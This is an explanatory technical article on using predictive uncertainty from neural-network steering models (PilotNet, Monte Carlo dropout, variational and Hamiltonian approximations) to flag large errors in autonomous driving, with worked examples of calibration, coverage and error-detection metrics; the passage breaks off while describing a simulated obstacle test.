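# Using predictive uncertainty from neural-network regression to flag large errors in autonomous driving

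## Steering prediction, predictive densities and how they are judged

An end-to-end learner for autonomous driving is a single neural network that maps camera images directly to a driving command, usually the steering angle. It learns this mapping from recordings of human drivers. The older, modular approach uses separate components to detect and track lane markings and other vehicles, and hand-written rules to turn their output into a manoeuvre. Most end-to-end networks return one number per image, without indicating how reliable it is.

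For each image, the model's predictive density spreads probability over all possible steering angles, and a wide density marks an uncertain prediction. Hoffmann and Klein, in *Marginally Calibrated Response Distributions for End-to-End Learning in Autonomous Driving*, name two uses for it: switching to manual control where uncertainty is high, and giving early warning of wrong predictions. Both uses require the density to be wider when the prediction is badly wrong. This property, error detection, is separate from calibration, and a model can have either without the other. Calibration is the agreement between the predicted probabilities and the angles that drivers choose over many images.

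### From camera image to steering command

Much of the research on uncertainty in steering starts from PilotNet, a neural network that NVIDIA engineers built in 2015 and 2016. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) names two earlier systems, ALVINN (1989) and DAVE (2006), as PilotNet's predecessors. Both learned from camera views paired with a human driver's steering. ALVINN showed that a neural network could steer a car on public roads. DAVE drove a small radio-controlled car and, in complex surroundings, crashed about every 20 metres.

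PilotNet takes one image from a forward-facing camera and returns one number, 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, chose the inverse because the radius becomes infinite on a straight road, while 1/r passes smoothly through zero from left turns (negative) to right turns (positive). The network has nine layers and about 250,000 parameters. A fixed first layer normalises the pixel values, five convolutional layers extract visual features by sliding small filters across the image, and three fully connected layers combine those features into the steering value. Hoffmann and Klein kept this architecture but trained it on the steering angle in degrees, as did Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*. A later version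 of PilotNet outputs a whole desired trajectory.

By 28 March 2016 the NVIDIA team had recorded about 72 hours of driving, mostly in central New Jersey, by day and night and in rain, fog and snow. For training they kept only video frames in which the driver stayed in a lane, and they included a higher share of frames from curves so that the network would not be biased towards driving straight. Good drivers seldom stray, so ordinary recordings contain few examples of a car correcting its course. The team therefore added images from two more cameras, to the left and right, along with artificially shifted and rotated views, and paired each with a steering command that would return the car to the desired position within two seconds.

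Evaluation began with a closed-loop test, in which the network's own commands determine the next image. Whenever the simulated car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator recorded an intervention. Each intervention counted as six seconds of lost autonomy, the time a person would need to take over, re-centre the car and restart self-steering. Ten interventions in 600 seconds give an autonomy of 90%. On a typical road drive in Monmouth County, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, so a warning signal would have to flag the remaining 2% in advance.

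PilotNet's output does not indicate how uncertain a prediction is. In the NVIDIA paper, Bojarski and colleagues gave the network an image of a forest with no road, and the activations of the first two layers looked mostly like noise. The output layer still returns a steering value for this image, in the same form as for a clear highway.

### What training on squared error assumes

Training adjusts the network's weights until the mean squared error between its output $f(x_i)$ and the recorded command $y_i$ is as small as possible:

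$$\mathrm{MSE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i-f(x_i)\bigr)^2 .$$

This is equivalent, as Hoffmann and Klein note, to fitting a homoscedastic Gaussian model, meaning one whose noise has the same width for every image. Suppose that $y_i=f(x_i)+\varepsilon_i$, where the noise $\varepsilon_i$ follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The negative logarithm of the likelihood of the data is then

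$$\frac{n}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2)+\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i-f(x_i)\bigr)^2 .$$

Only the sum on the right depends on the weights, so for any value of $\sigma$, the weights that make the data most likely are those that minimise the squared error. Minimising over $\sigma^2$ then gives the mean squared error. Any network of this kind therefore provides a predictive density without extra training. The density is a normal distribution centred on the predicted angle, with variance equal to the mean squared error. If the root-mean-square error is 2°, the 95% interval is the prediction plus or minus 3.9°, both on an empty straight road and at a confusing junction.

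The spread of real errors varies with the driving situation. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) reports results for a network trained to copy driving in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Its squared validation error on right turns stayed at about twice the error on straight stretches, and its error on left turns reached about 2.6 times the error on straight stretches late in training. The standard deviation of the error was therefore roughly 1.4 to 1.6 times as large on turns. A constant-width model averages over the two situations, so its intervals are too wide on straight stretches and too narrow on turns.

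The same experiment gives a reason not to rely too heavily on average error. Between the tenth and fiftieth passes through the training data, the validation loss roughly halved, but the score for detecting turns, the measure closest to a driving decision, rose only from 0.78 to 0.82.

### An obstacle that one can pass on either side

Even without the Gaussian assumption, minimising squared error pushes the network's output for each image towards the mean of the steering angles that drivers choose when faced with that image. The mean is a sensible choice for most frames, but for some it is the worst available.

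Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, describe a car that meets an obstacle in the middle of the road. Steering left avoids it and so does steering right, with equal probability. Put numbers on the case: half of the drivers swerve 10° to the left, half swerve 10° to the right, and each group varies with a standard deviation of 1°. For any single prediction $a$ the expected squared error is

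$$E\bigl[(Y-a)^2\bigr]=\mathrm{Var}(Y)+\bigl(E[Y]-a\bigr)^2 .$$

Here the mean is 0° and the variance is 1 + 100 = 101. Predicting 0°, which is straight ahead, gives an expected squared error of 101 squared degrees, while predicting either safe swerve gives 201. Training on squared error therefore favours 0°, an angle that hits the obstacle and that practically no driver in the data chose.

Bishop's *Mixture Density Networks*, a 1994 report, makes the general point that the average of several correct values may not be correct. *RoCUS* (2020), a work on understanding robot controllers, rejects squared error for the same reason when training a small robot to find its way among obstacles. The data include moves to both the left and the right, and their average leads to a head-on collision. PilotNet avoided much of the difficulty by training only on frames in which the driver was keeping to a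 lane. This removes many of the situations in which two different commands fit the same picture, but a system meant for ordinary traffic cannot leave them out.

A Gaussian whose width varies from image to image can signal uncertainty, but it can't represent two separate steering options. If drivers avoid the obstacle by steering to either −10° or +10°, the best-fitting single Gaussian has a mean of 0° and a standard deviation of about 10°. That width would rightly set off an alarm, but the density would still peak in the direction of the obstacle. A density with peaks at −10° and +10° represents both options, so a controller can choose one. Hoffmann and Klein look for this pattern at a fork in the road, where each valid direction should have its own peak.

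### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

More driving data would not narrow the wide density at the obstacle, because half of the drivers would still go left and half would go right. Aleatoric uncertainty is spread that remains however much data one collects, and it includes sensor noise. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, define aleatoric uncertainty as noise inherent in the observations. They separate a homoscedastic form, which is constant across inputs, from a heteroscedastic form, which changes with the input. The heteroscedastic form matters more in driving, as the wider errors on turns suggest.

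Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Michelmore and two co-authors gave an example in 2018 of a network trained only on highways that receives an image of a dirt track. The network will still return a steering angle, but many other settings of its weights would have fitted the highway data equally well, and those settings may give very different angles for the dirt track. If the method works as intended, distribution shift shows up as epistemic uncertainty when the car meets conditions that differ from those in the training data. The definition by reducibility has critics, and *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) rejects it in its title, but it remains the usual one in the driving literature.

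When several models, or several random versions of one model, each produce a density for the same image, the law of total variance combines the two parts. Let $m$ stand for the model. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid x)=\underbrace{E_m\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid x,m)\bigr]}_{\text{average spread within the models}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_m\bigl(E[Y\mid x,m]\bigr)}_{\text{disagreement between the models}} .$$

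If three equally weighted models predict 2°, 4° and 6°, each with a standard deviation of 1°, the average variance within the models is 1 and the mean prediction is 4°. The deviations from that mean are −2°, 0° and 2°, so their mean square is 8/3, or 2.67. The divisor is three rather than two because the models are the whole mixture, not a sample from a larger one. The total variance is 1 + 2.67 = 3.67, so the standard deviation is 1.9°. In *Shifts*, a dataset of real-world distribution shifts that includes self-driving data, Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) use this sum as their uncertainty measure for regression with groups of models.

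Researchers usually interpret the first term as aleatoric uncertainty and the second as epistemic, but this is safe only if each model can represent the situation. Suppose that at the obstacle one Gaussian model predicts −10° and another +10°, both with a standard deviation of 1°. The formula gives 1 + 100 and attributes the 100 to disagreement between models, although the road situation causes it and no amount of data would remove it. A single model with a two-peaked density would give the same total of 101 but put all of it in the first term. Agreement between models can also be misleading. If three models make the same mistake and all predict 4°, the second term is zero, however large the error.

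### Calibration, coverage and sharpness

Because a predictive density gives probabilities, a single recorded steering angle can hardly confirm or refute it, so judging it requires many frames. Hoffmann and Klein apply definitions to steering that come from weather forecasting and statistics, as formulated in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007).

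For each frame $t=1,\dots,T$, the model outputs a cumulative distribution function $F_t$ for the steering angle. $F_t(y)$ is the predicted probability that the angle is at most $y$, and $F_t^{-1}(p)$ is the predicted $p$-quantile. The recorded angle $y_t$ is one draw from an unobserved true distribution $G_t$. An ideal forecaster would have $F_t=G_t$ for every frame. The calibration conditions below follow from this equality but are weaker than it.

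**Marginal calibration** requires the average of the predicted distributions to equal the overall distribution of observed angles:

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}F_t(y)=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}G_t(y)\qquad\text{for all } y .$$

In practice one replaces the right-hand side with the share of recorded angles at or below $y$. On a highway most angles are close to zero, so a model fails the test if its densities, averaged over the drive, put much probability on sharp turns.

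Marginal calibration does not guarantee accurate predictions for individual frames. In one of Gneiting and colleagues' artificial examples, the true mean for each case, $\mu_t$, is drawn symmetrically around zero, and a sign-biased forecaster always centres its density on $-\mu_t$. On a road with equally many left and right bends, this model would steer the wrong way in every bend. It would still be marginally calibrated, because its left and right errors cancel in the average.

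**Probabilistic calibration** requires observed angles to fall below the predicted $p$-quantile in a fraction $p$ of cases, for every $p$:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}G_t\bigl(F_t^{-1}(p)\bigr)\to p\qquad\text{for all } p\in(0,1) .$$

The practical check uses the probability integral transform, $p_t=F_t(y_t)$, which is the position of the recorded angle within its predicted distribution. For a calibrated model, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1. A histogram with a hump in the middle points to densities that are too wide, a U-shape usually to densities that are too narrow, and a slope to bias. The sign-biased model passes the marginal test but fails this one, and other models can do the reverse, so neither condition implies the other. Gneiting and colleagues also define a third mode, exceedance calibration, but found no obvious way to check it on real data.

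**Coverage** is the share of observed values that fall inside the prediction intervals. A central interval at level $1-\alpha$ runs from $L_t=F_t^{-1}(\alpha/2)$ to $U_t=F_t^{-1}(1-\alpha/2)$, and its empirical coverage is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\{L_t\le y_t\le U_t\} ,$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A 90% interval should contain the recorded angle in about 900 of 1,000 frames. Probabilistic calibration guarantees correct coverage at every level. Correct coverage at one level guarantees much less, and since it is an average it can hide exactly the frames that matter. Suppose that nine tenths of a drive is straight road. Coverage of 95% there and 45% in the bends gives 90% overall.

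**Sharpness** is the concentration of the predicted densities, which one can measure by the average width of the intervals,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(U_t-L_t) .$$

Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, not on the observations. Gneiting and colleagues propose seeking the sharpest densities among those that are calibrated, so on their view a narrow density that is not calibrated has no merit.

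Scoring rules combine both qualities into one number, and lower is better for the two common ones. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the predicted density at the recorded angle, and it heavily penalizes a narrow density in the wrong place. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is $\int\bigl(F_t(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y_t\le z\}\bigr)^2dz$, which is in degrees and reduces to the absolute error when the forecast is a single point. Both are proper, meaning that on average no forecast scores better than the true distribution.

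A simulation by Gneiting and colleagues shows how much the calibration checks can miss. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew a mean from a standard normal distribution and then an outcome around that mean with variance 1. The ideal forecaster knows the mean. The climatological forecaster ignores it and always issues the overall distribution of outcomes, like a forecast based on long-run climate records. The unfocused forecaster knows the mean but blends the right density with a copy shifted up or down by one unit. Hamill's forecaster picks at random among three distorted forecasts.

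| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width of 90% intervals | Logarithmic score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |

All four have almost the same coverage and probability integral transform histograms, but they differ in width and in the two scores. Correct coverage, reported without a measure of sharpness or a score, therefore doesn't rule out a steering model whose predictions don't depend on the road.

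### Measures of error detection

In error detection, we test whether the model's uncertainty $u_t$, for example its predicted standard deviation, identifies the individual frames where the prediction has a large error. We first have to define a large error, for instance as one above a limit in degrees, such as 5°. Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal instead labelled 200 test images by hand. They drew a straight line from the car at the predicted angle, covering about three seconds of travel, and marked the prediction as unsafe if the line left the road.

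The alarm sounds whenever $u_t$ exceeds a threshold $c$. Every frame then falls into one of four groups: large errors with an alarm (true positives, TP), large errors without one (false negatives, FN), acceptable predictions with an alarm (false positives, FP) and acceptable predictions without one (true negatives, TN). Three ratios describe the result:

$$\text{true alarm rate}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad \text{false alarm rate}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP} .$$

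The true alarm rate, or recall, is the share of large errors that trigger the alarm. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable predictions that trigger it. Precision is the share of alarms that are triggered by large errors.

Lowering the threshold raises both alarm rates. Plotting one against the other for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen frame with a large error has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen frame without one, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

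AUROC does not depend on how rare large errors are, but precision does, and in driving the difference is considerable. If 100 of 10,000 frames have large errors, an alarm that catches 80 of them and also flags 5% of the other 9,900 frames raises 495 false alarms. Its true alarm rate is 80% and its false alarm rate is 5%, but its precision is 80 out of 575, or 14%. PilotNet processes 30 frames a second, so all these false alarms would occur in less than six minutes of driving. Many would occur in consecutive frames, and a real system could merge neighbouring alarms into one, but a passenger would still get far more false warnings than true ones.

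Papers also differ in what the alarm is supposed to detect. *Forecasting the Past* (2026), which is about predicting vehicle trajectories, reports AUROC for recognising scenes from shifted conditions, such as another city or different weather. Malinin and colleagues object to treating such shifts as equivalent to large errors, because a model may be accurate in a shifted scene and may fail in a type of scene that is rare in the training data. A high AUROC for distribution shift is therefore only indirect evidence that the alarm detects large errors.

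The error-retention curve avoids the need for a cut-off between good and bad predictions. Sort the frames from the least to the most uncertain and let $e_{(1)},\dots,e_{(T)}$ be their errors in that order, for instance squared errors. Keep the model's predictions for the $k$ least uncertain frames and replace all the others with the correct angle, as if a faultless human had taken them over. The remaining average error is

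$$R\!\left(\frac{k}{T}\right)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{k}e_{(i)} .$$

The curve plots $R$ against the retained fraction $k/T$. The area under it is the R-AUC, and lower is better. For example, if four frames have squared errors of 1, 1, 1 and 25 and the model is most uncertain about the last one, the curve stays low until that frame is added at the end, and the area is 1.25. The area is 5.75 if the model is least uncertain about that frame, and 3.5 on average if the frames are ordered at random.

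The area falls when either the uncertainty ranking or the predictions improve, and *Shifts 2.0* (2022) illustrates each case with a schematic comparison. Two networks whose uncertainties rank errors equally well can therefore have different areas if their accuracy differs. A variant, the F1-retention curve, sets a threshold for acceptable error and measures how well low uncertainty identifies the predictions that meet it. The curve plots F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a larger area is better.

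Both curves are based on an idealised human who can correct one frame and hand back control for the next. Bojarski and colleagues instead assumed six seconds per intervention, or 180 frames at PilotNet's frame rate.

### Why calibration does not imply error detection

The climatological forecaster has an exact counterpart in steering. Let $\bar G$ be the overall distribution of angles in the data, and let a model output $F_t=\bar G$ for every frame. Its average prediction is $\bar G$, so it is marginally calibrated. It is also probabilistically calibrated, since

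$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}G_t\bigl(\bar G^{-1}(p)\bigr)\to\bar G\bigl(\bar G^{-1}(p)\bigr)=p ,$$

and its intervals have correct coverage at every level. Its uncertainty, however, is the same number for every frame. All comparisons between frames end in a tie, the AUROC is exactly 0.5, and no threshold can separate a dangerous frame from a harmless one.

That model is unrealistically simple, and its low sharpness would reveal the problem. A more realistic version uses a good network to predict the angle and places the same distribution around every prediction, namely the overall distribution of the network's errors. These densities are fairly sharp, and they are probabilistically calibrated as long as new errors follow the same distribution as the old ones. But they all have the same width, so they cannot rank predictions by likely error. *Calibrated Uncertainty for Molecular Property Prediction*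 (2021) makes the same observation in chemistry, where a constant uncertainty equal to the average error counts as well calibrated but is of little use.

A model can also be calibrated when its widths vary from frame to frame but are unrelated to its errors. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (Levi, Gispan and colleagues, 2019) constructs such a case. The target $y_t$ follows a standard normal distribution. The model draws an independent standard normal number $z_t$ and predicts a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, centred on zero with scale $|z_t|$. The position of $y_t$ within this distribution depends only on the ratio $y_t/|z_t|$. The ratio of two independent standard normal variables follows a standard Cauchy distribution, and by symmetry this still holds when the denominator is replaced by its absolute value. $F_t(y_t)$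 is therefore uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the model is perfectly calibrated in the probabilistic sense. In an experiment on 50,000 synthetic samples, Levi and colleagues also found that randomly generated standard deviations could pass the quantile test after recalibration.

Miscalibration need not affect how a model ranks frames by uncertainty. Multiplying every standard deviation in a calibrated Gaussian model by ten widens its 90% intervals from 1.64 to 16.4 true standard deviations on each side, so they contain practically every observation. Dividing by ten instead narrows them so that they contain about 13%. Both changes ruin coverage but keep the frames in the same order. AUROC and the error-retention curve depend only on that order, so neither changes. Alarm rates and precision also stay the same if the threshold is rescaled by the same factor. But a threshold fixed beforehand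 at, say, 3° would flag nearly everything or nearly nothing, which is the practical reason to care about calibration even when the only aim is a warning. Multiplying all standard deviations by one constant can therefore repair coverage but cannot improve the ranking.

The word "overconfident" has caused some confusion because it is used in two senses. Levi and colleagues use it for standard deviations that are too small in general, a scale error that can be corrected by multiplying by one constant. Hoffmann and Klein use it for a model that gives low predictive variance to predictions that turn out wrong. This ranking error is more dangerous for a car that relies on the variance to trigger a request for help.

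The independence holds for calibration in the averaged senses above. Levi and colleagues proposed a stricter definition that narrows the gap. With predicted mean $\mu(x)$ and predicted variance $\sigma(x)^2$, they require

$$E\bigl[(\mu(x)-y)^2\mid\sigma(x)^2=s^2\bigr]=s^2\qquad\text{for every } s .$$

Among all frames with a predicted standard deviation of 2°, the mean squared error must be 4. To test this they sort the frames into $N$ bins by predicted standard deviation and compare, in each bin $j$, the root of the mean predicted variance, $\mathrm{RMV}(j)$, with the actual root-mean-square error, $\mathrm{RMSE}(j)$. The expected normalized calibration error is the average relative gap,

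$$\mathrm{ENCE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{|\mathrm{RMV}(j)-\mathrm{RMSE}(j)|}{\mathrm{RMV}(j)} .$$

The random-width models fail this test, but a constant width still passes it. The coefficient of variation of the predicted standard deviations, which is zero when all widths are equal, is therefore also reported. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021), a literature review, discusses both this definition of calibration and the quantile-based one, and concludes that how to define calibration for regression is still an open research question.

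If a model meets the stricter condition and its widths vary, a wider density means a larger error on average, but many alarms will still be false. Suppose that errors are Gaussian, with a true standard deviation of 1° in 90% of frames and 3° in the other 10%, and that the model predicts both values exactly. An alarm on every 3° frame then catches virtually every error above 5°, but only 9.6% of those frames contain such an error. The remaining alarms, about 90%, are false, and a better estimate of the standard deviation could not remove them because the model's estimate is already exact.

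## Dropout and Bayesian weights in a simulated car

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. When plausible weights give different steering angles for the same image, the predictive density widens, so the approach is a direct attempt to measure epistemic uncertainty. Two University of Oxford studies used driving simulators to test whether the approach gives warning of wrong angles and collisions.

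### Three approximations to the posterior

Training starts from a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over the weights that expresses what one assumes before seeing any data, often a normal distribution with mean zero. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the training data $D$ to give the posterior $p(w\mid D)$, and the predictive density for an image $x$ averages over it:

$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)},\qquad p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw .$$

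Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a network of PilotNet's size. Instead, one draws a limited number of weight settings from an approximate posterior, runs the image through the network with each setting, and treats the outputs as a sample from the predictive density.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws weight settings by a guided random walk. It treats the current weights as the position of a particle, gives the particle a random push, follows its motion for several steps, and accepts or rejects the end point. In the long run, the walk visits each region of weight space in proportion to its posterior probability. HMC assumes nothing about the shape of the posterior, but it needs a lot of computation.

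Mean-field variational inference (VI) approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution, in which every weight has its own independent normal distribution. Training adjusts the means and variances to bring this approximation as close to the posterior as possible. Sampling from it then takes little compute, but it does not capture how a change in one weight can compensate for a change in another.

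Monte Carlo dropout is cheaper still, because it reuses a technique that many networks already contain.

### Dropout from mask to variance

Dropout was originally a way to reduce overfitting. At each training step, a random mask switches off some of the units in a layer, so the network can't rely on any one of them. Networks normally make predictions without these masks. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) kept the masks during prediction and interpreted the resulting random networks as draws from an approximate posterior.

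For a single image the procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a mask that switches off each unit with probability $d$, the dropout rate.
2. Divide the outputs of the remaining units by $1-d$, so that their expected total stays the same.
3. Run the image through this thinned network and record the steering angle $\hat y_t$.
4. Repeat with new masks until there are $T$ angles.

The prediction is the mean of the angles, $\bar y$, and the predictive variance is

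$$\mathrm{Var}(y)\approx\frac{1}{\tau}+\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t^{\,2}-\bar y^{\,2} .$$

The last two terms measure how much the thinned networks' predictions differ. The constant $1/\tau$ represents observation noise and is the same for every image.

A tiny example shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that three units in the last hidden layer contribute 2°, 2° and −1° to the steering angle, which makes 3°, and that the dropout rate is 0.1. With all three units on, the output is 3/0.9 = 3.3°. Without the third it is 4.4°, and without one of the others 1.1°. If $c_i$ is the contribution of unit $i$, the variance over all possible masks is

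$$\frac{d}{1-d}\sum_i c_i^2=\frac{0.1}{0.9}\,(4+4+1)=1 ,$$

so the standard deviation is 1°. If nine units contribute a third of a degree each, the prediction is again 3° but the standard deviation is only 0.33°. Loquercio, Segu and Scaramuzza (2019), in *A General Framework for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, explain the usefulness of dropout in this way. A network develops redundant representations of inputs that it meets often, so losing a few units hardly changes the output. For rare inputs it has no such redundancy, and the outputs scatter.

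The formula also shows two weaknesses. Doubling every contribution turns the 3° prediction into 6° and doubles the standard deviation, so dropout's uncertainty estimate may be higher in sharp bends simply because the angles are larger. The formula also doesn't include the amount of training data, so more data can reduce the variance only by changing the learned weights, whereas a true posterior generally narrows as evidence accumulates.

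The standard deviation also depends strongly on the dropout rate. In this example, raising the rate from 0.05 to 0.5 with the same weights multiplies the standard deviation by 4.4. *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) attributes dropout's poorer calibration compared with ensembles to this sensitivity. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) notes, for models of car-body crashes, that the variance collapses if the rate is too low and the predictions deteriorate if it is too high. Concrete dropout avoids setting the rate by hand by replacing the on-off mask with a smooth approximation, so that each layer's rate can be learned during training along with the weights. If dropout acts only on the inputs to the output layer, changing the rate multiplies all standard deviations by the same factor, which affects calibration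 but not error detection.

In the appendix to their paper, Gal and Ghahramani prove that a network with dropout before every weight layer is equivalent to an approximation of a deep Gaussian process, an established Bayesian model. Driving studies often use dropout in only some of the layers. The proof doesn't cover those networks, so it doesn't support a Bayesian interpretation of the scatter in their outputs.

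### Wrong angles and crashes in the Udacity simulator

In 2018 Michelmore and colleagues trained two versions of PilotNet on 24,496 images from a driving simulator made by the online school Udacity, setting aside a fifth of them for testing. One version predicted the steering angle by regression. The other used classification, dividing the simulator's range of −25° to +25° into 200 classes, each 0.25° wide, and returning a probability for each. Both used 128 dropout passes per image. An ordinary desktop computer kept up with the simulator, which sent about six frames a second.

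The regression network offers one measure of uncertainty, the predictive variance. The classification network offers three. Let $p_{t,c}$ be the probability that pass $t$ gives to class $c$, and $\bar p_c$ the average over the passes. The variation ratio is the share of passes that do not vote for the most popular class. Predictive entropy measures how widely the averaged probabilities spread, and mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the single passes:

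$$H=-\sum_c\bar p_c\log\bar p_c,\qquad I=H+\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t,c}p_{t,c}\log p_{t,c} .$$

If the only classes are left and right and every pass gives each a probability of one half, the entropy is 0.69 (in natural logarithms) and the mutual information is zero, because the passes all make the same prediction. If half of the passes instead give left a probability of one and the other half give right a probability of one, the entropy and the mutual information are both 0.69. Mutual information therefore measures only disagreement between the passes. None of the three measures accounts for the distance between classes, so a split between two neighbouring classes counts as much as a split between hard left and hard right.

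One of the two tests used the 200 hand-labelled images to check whether uncertainty was higher where the predicted angle was wrong. The variance of the regression network reached an AUROC of 0.64, not far above chance, and the mutual information of the classification network reached 0.77. At a threshold of 0.612, mutual information flagged 81% of the unsafe predictions and 28% of the safe ones. At these rates, if 5% of all predictions were unsafe, only 13% of the flagged predictions would be unsafe. Michelmore and colleagues also chose the threshold using the same images on which they reported the rates, which tends to make the rates look better than they would on new images.

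The gap between 0.64 and 0.77 doesn't prove that mutual information is the better measure, because the two networks made different predictions and therefore different mistakes. The classification network also drove better, averaging at most one crash per lap against two for the regression network, although it picked exactly the right class only 67% of the time.

The regression network also shows that poor calibration need not affect error detection. Michelmore and colleagues report $\tau=0.00328$, which makes the constant $1/\tau$ about 305 and the standard deviation of the predictive density at least 17.5. The network's root-mean-square error was 0.11. If both numbers are in the same unit, the standard deviation was nearly 160 times the typical error, and the density's intervals would have contained practically every recorded angle. The constant has no effect on the AUROC because it is the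 same for every image.

The other test was closed-loop. The simulated car drove at around 15 miles per hour until it crashed, and the researchers compared the uncertainty one to six seconds earlier with values from normal driving. Mutual information was most informative three seconds ahead, when the car was about 20 metres from the crash. A threshold of 0.501 then caught 73% of the crashes, with a false alarm rate of 28%. For the first five crashes, the paper lists the moment when mutual information first passed the threshold and the moment of its clearest peak:

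| Crash | Threshold first passed (seconds before) | Clearest peak (seconds before) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 4.5 |

The early times in the middle column are weak evidence of advance warning. A false alarm rate of 28% at six frames a second means that about 1.7 frames per second exceed the threshold in normal driving, so one would expect such a frame in the seven seconds before almost any event. The peaks are more distinctive, but they came anywhere from 1.2 to 5.2 seconds before the crash, and a controller can recognise a peak only after it has passed.

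### Decision confidence and the sampling bound

In 2019 Michelmore and colleagues moved to the more realistic CARLA simulator and compared all three approximations. They again used classification, dividing CARLA's steering scale of −1 to 1 into steps of 0.1, much coarser than the 200 classes of the earlier study. The images were only 64 by 48 pixels, in greyscale, and all the training data came from clear weather at noon.

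Only the last layers of these networks were Bayesian. The convolutional layers had fixed weights, and the VI and HMC versions took their visual features from those of the dropout network, so none of the densities include uncertainty about the features. If the fixed layers produce the same features for an unfamiliar object as for an empty road, all the sampled networks receive the same wrong features and may well make similar predictions.

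The study's main new measure is decision confidence. Let $\pi(o)$ be the steering command that the controller chooses for image $o$, and $f^{w}(o)$ the command from a network with randomly drawn weights $w$. Decision confidence is the probability mass near the chosen command,

$$\eta=P\bigl(|f^{w}(o)-\pi(o)|\le\varepsilon\bigr) ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance that the designer sets. It is low if the predictive density is wide, and also if the density has a second peak far from the chosen command. At the obstacle that one can pass on either side, suppose that half of the sampled networks steer to −10° and half to +10°. A controller that picks −10° has a decision confidence of about 0.5. One that takes the mean and drives straight ahead has a confidence of about zero, so the measure exposes the very error that training on squared error encourages.

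To estimate $\eta$ one draws $n$ sets of weights and counts the share $\hat\eta$ of commands that lie within the tolerance. Each draw is a yes-or-no trial, so a Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how far a sample share can stray from the true probability, gives

$$P\bigl(|\hat\eta-\eta|>\theta\bigr)\le 2e^{-2n\theta^2} .$$

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most $\gamma$ and solving for $n$ leads to the condition in the paper:

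$$n>\frac{1}{2\theta^2}\ln\frac{2}{\gamma} .$$

For an error of at most $\theta=0.05$ with a failure probability of $\gamma=0.05$, the right-hand side is $\ln 40/0.005=3.689/0.005=737.8$, so 738 samples are enough. Reducing $\theta$ to 0.01 raises the number to 18,445, while reducing $\gamma$ to 0.01 and keeping $\theta=0.05$ raises it only to 1,060. With $\gamma=0.05$, the 128 passes of the 2018 study would determine $\eta$ to within 0.12, which is too coarse for a warning system whose two confidence thresholds, 0.7 and 0.6, are only 0.1 apart.

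The guarantee covers the estimate of the model's confidence, not the correctness of the steering angle. If every sampled network steers towards the same tree, $\hat\eta$ is 1 and the bound holds, but the car still crashes. Drawing more samples brings $\hat\eta$ closer to the share implied by the approximate posterior, but does not test whether that posterior is reliable.

Michelmore and colleagues apply the same bound to a more tangible quantity, probabilistic safety, which is the probability that the car stays within a safe region for a set period. Each trial is one simulated drive, so 738 drives are enough to estimate this probability to within 0.05. The result describes actual driving outcomes, but only in the simulator and for the mix of conditions the researchers chose to simulate.

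### An obstacle and a roundabout

In the obstacle test the car started 40 metres from a stationary vehicle. Three kinds of warning could change what it did:

- If decision confidence fell below 0.7, the car slowed down and alerted the operator.
- If it fell below 0.6, the car braked and asked the operator to take over.
- If confidence was at least 0.7 but mutual information exceeded 0.45, the car slowed down.

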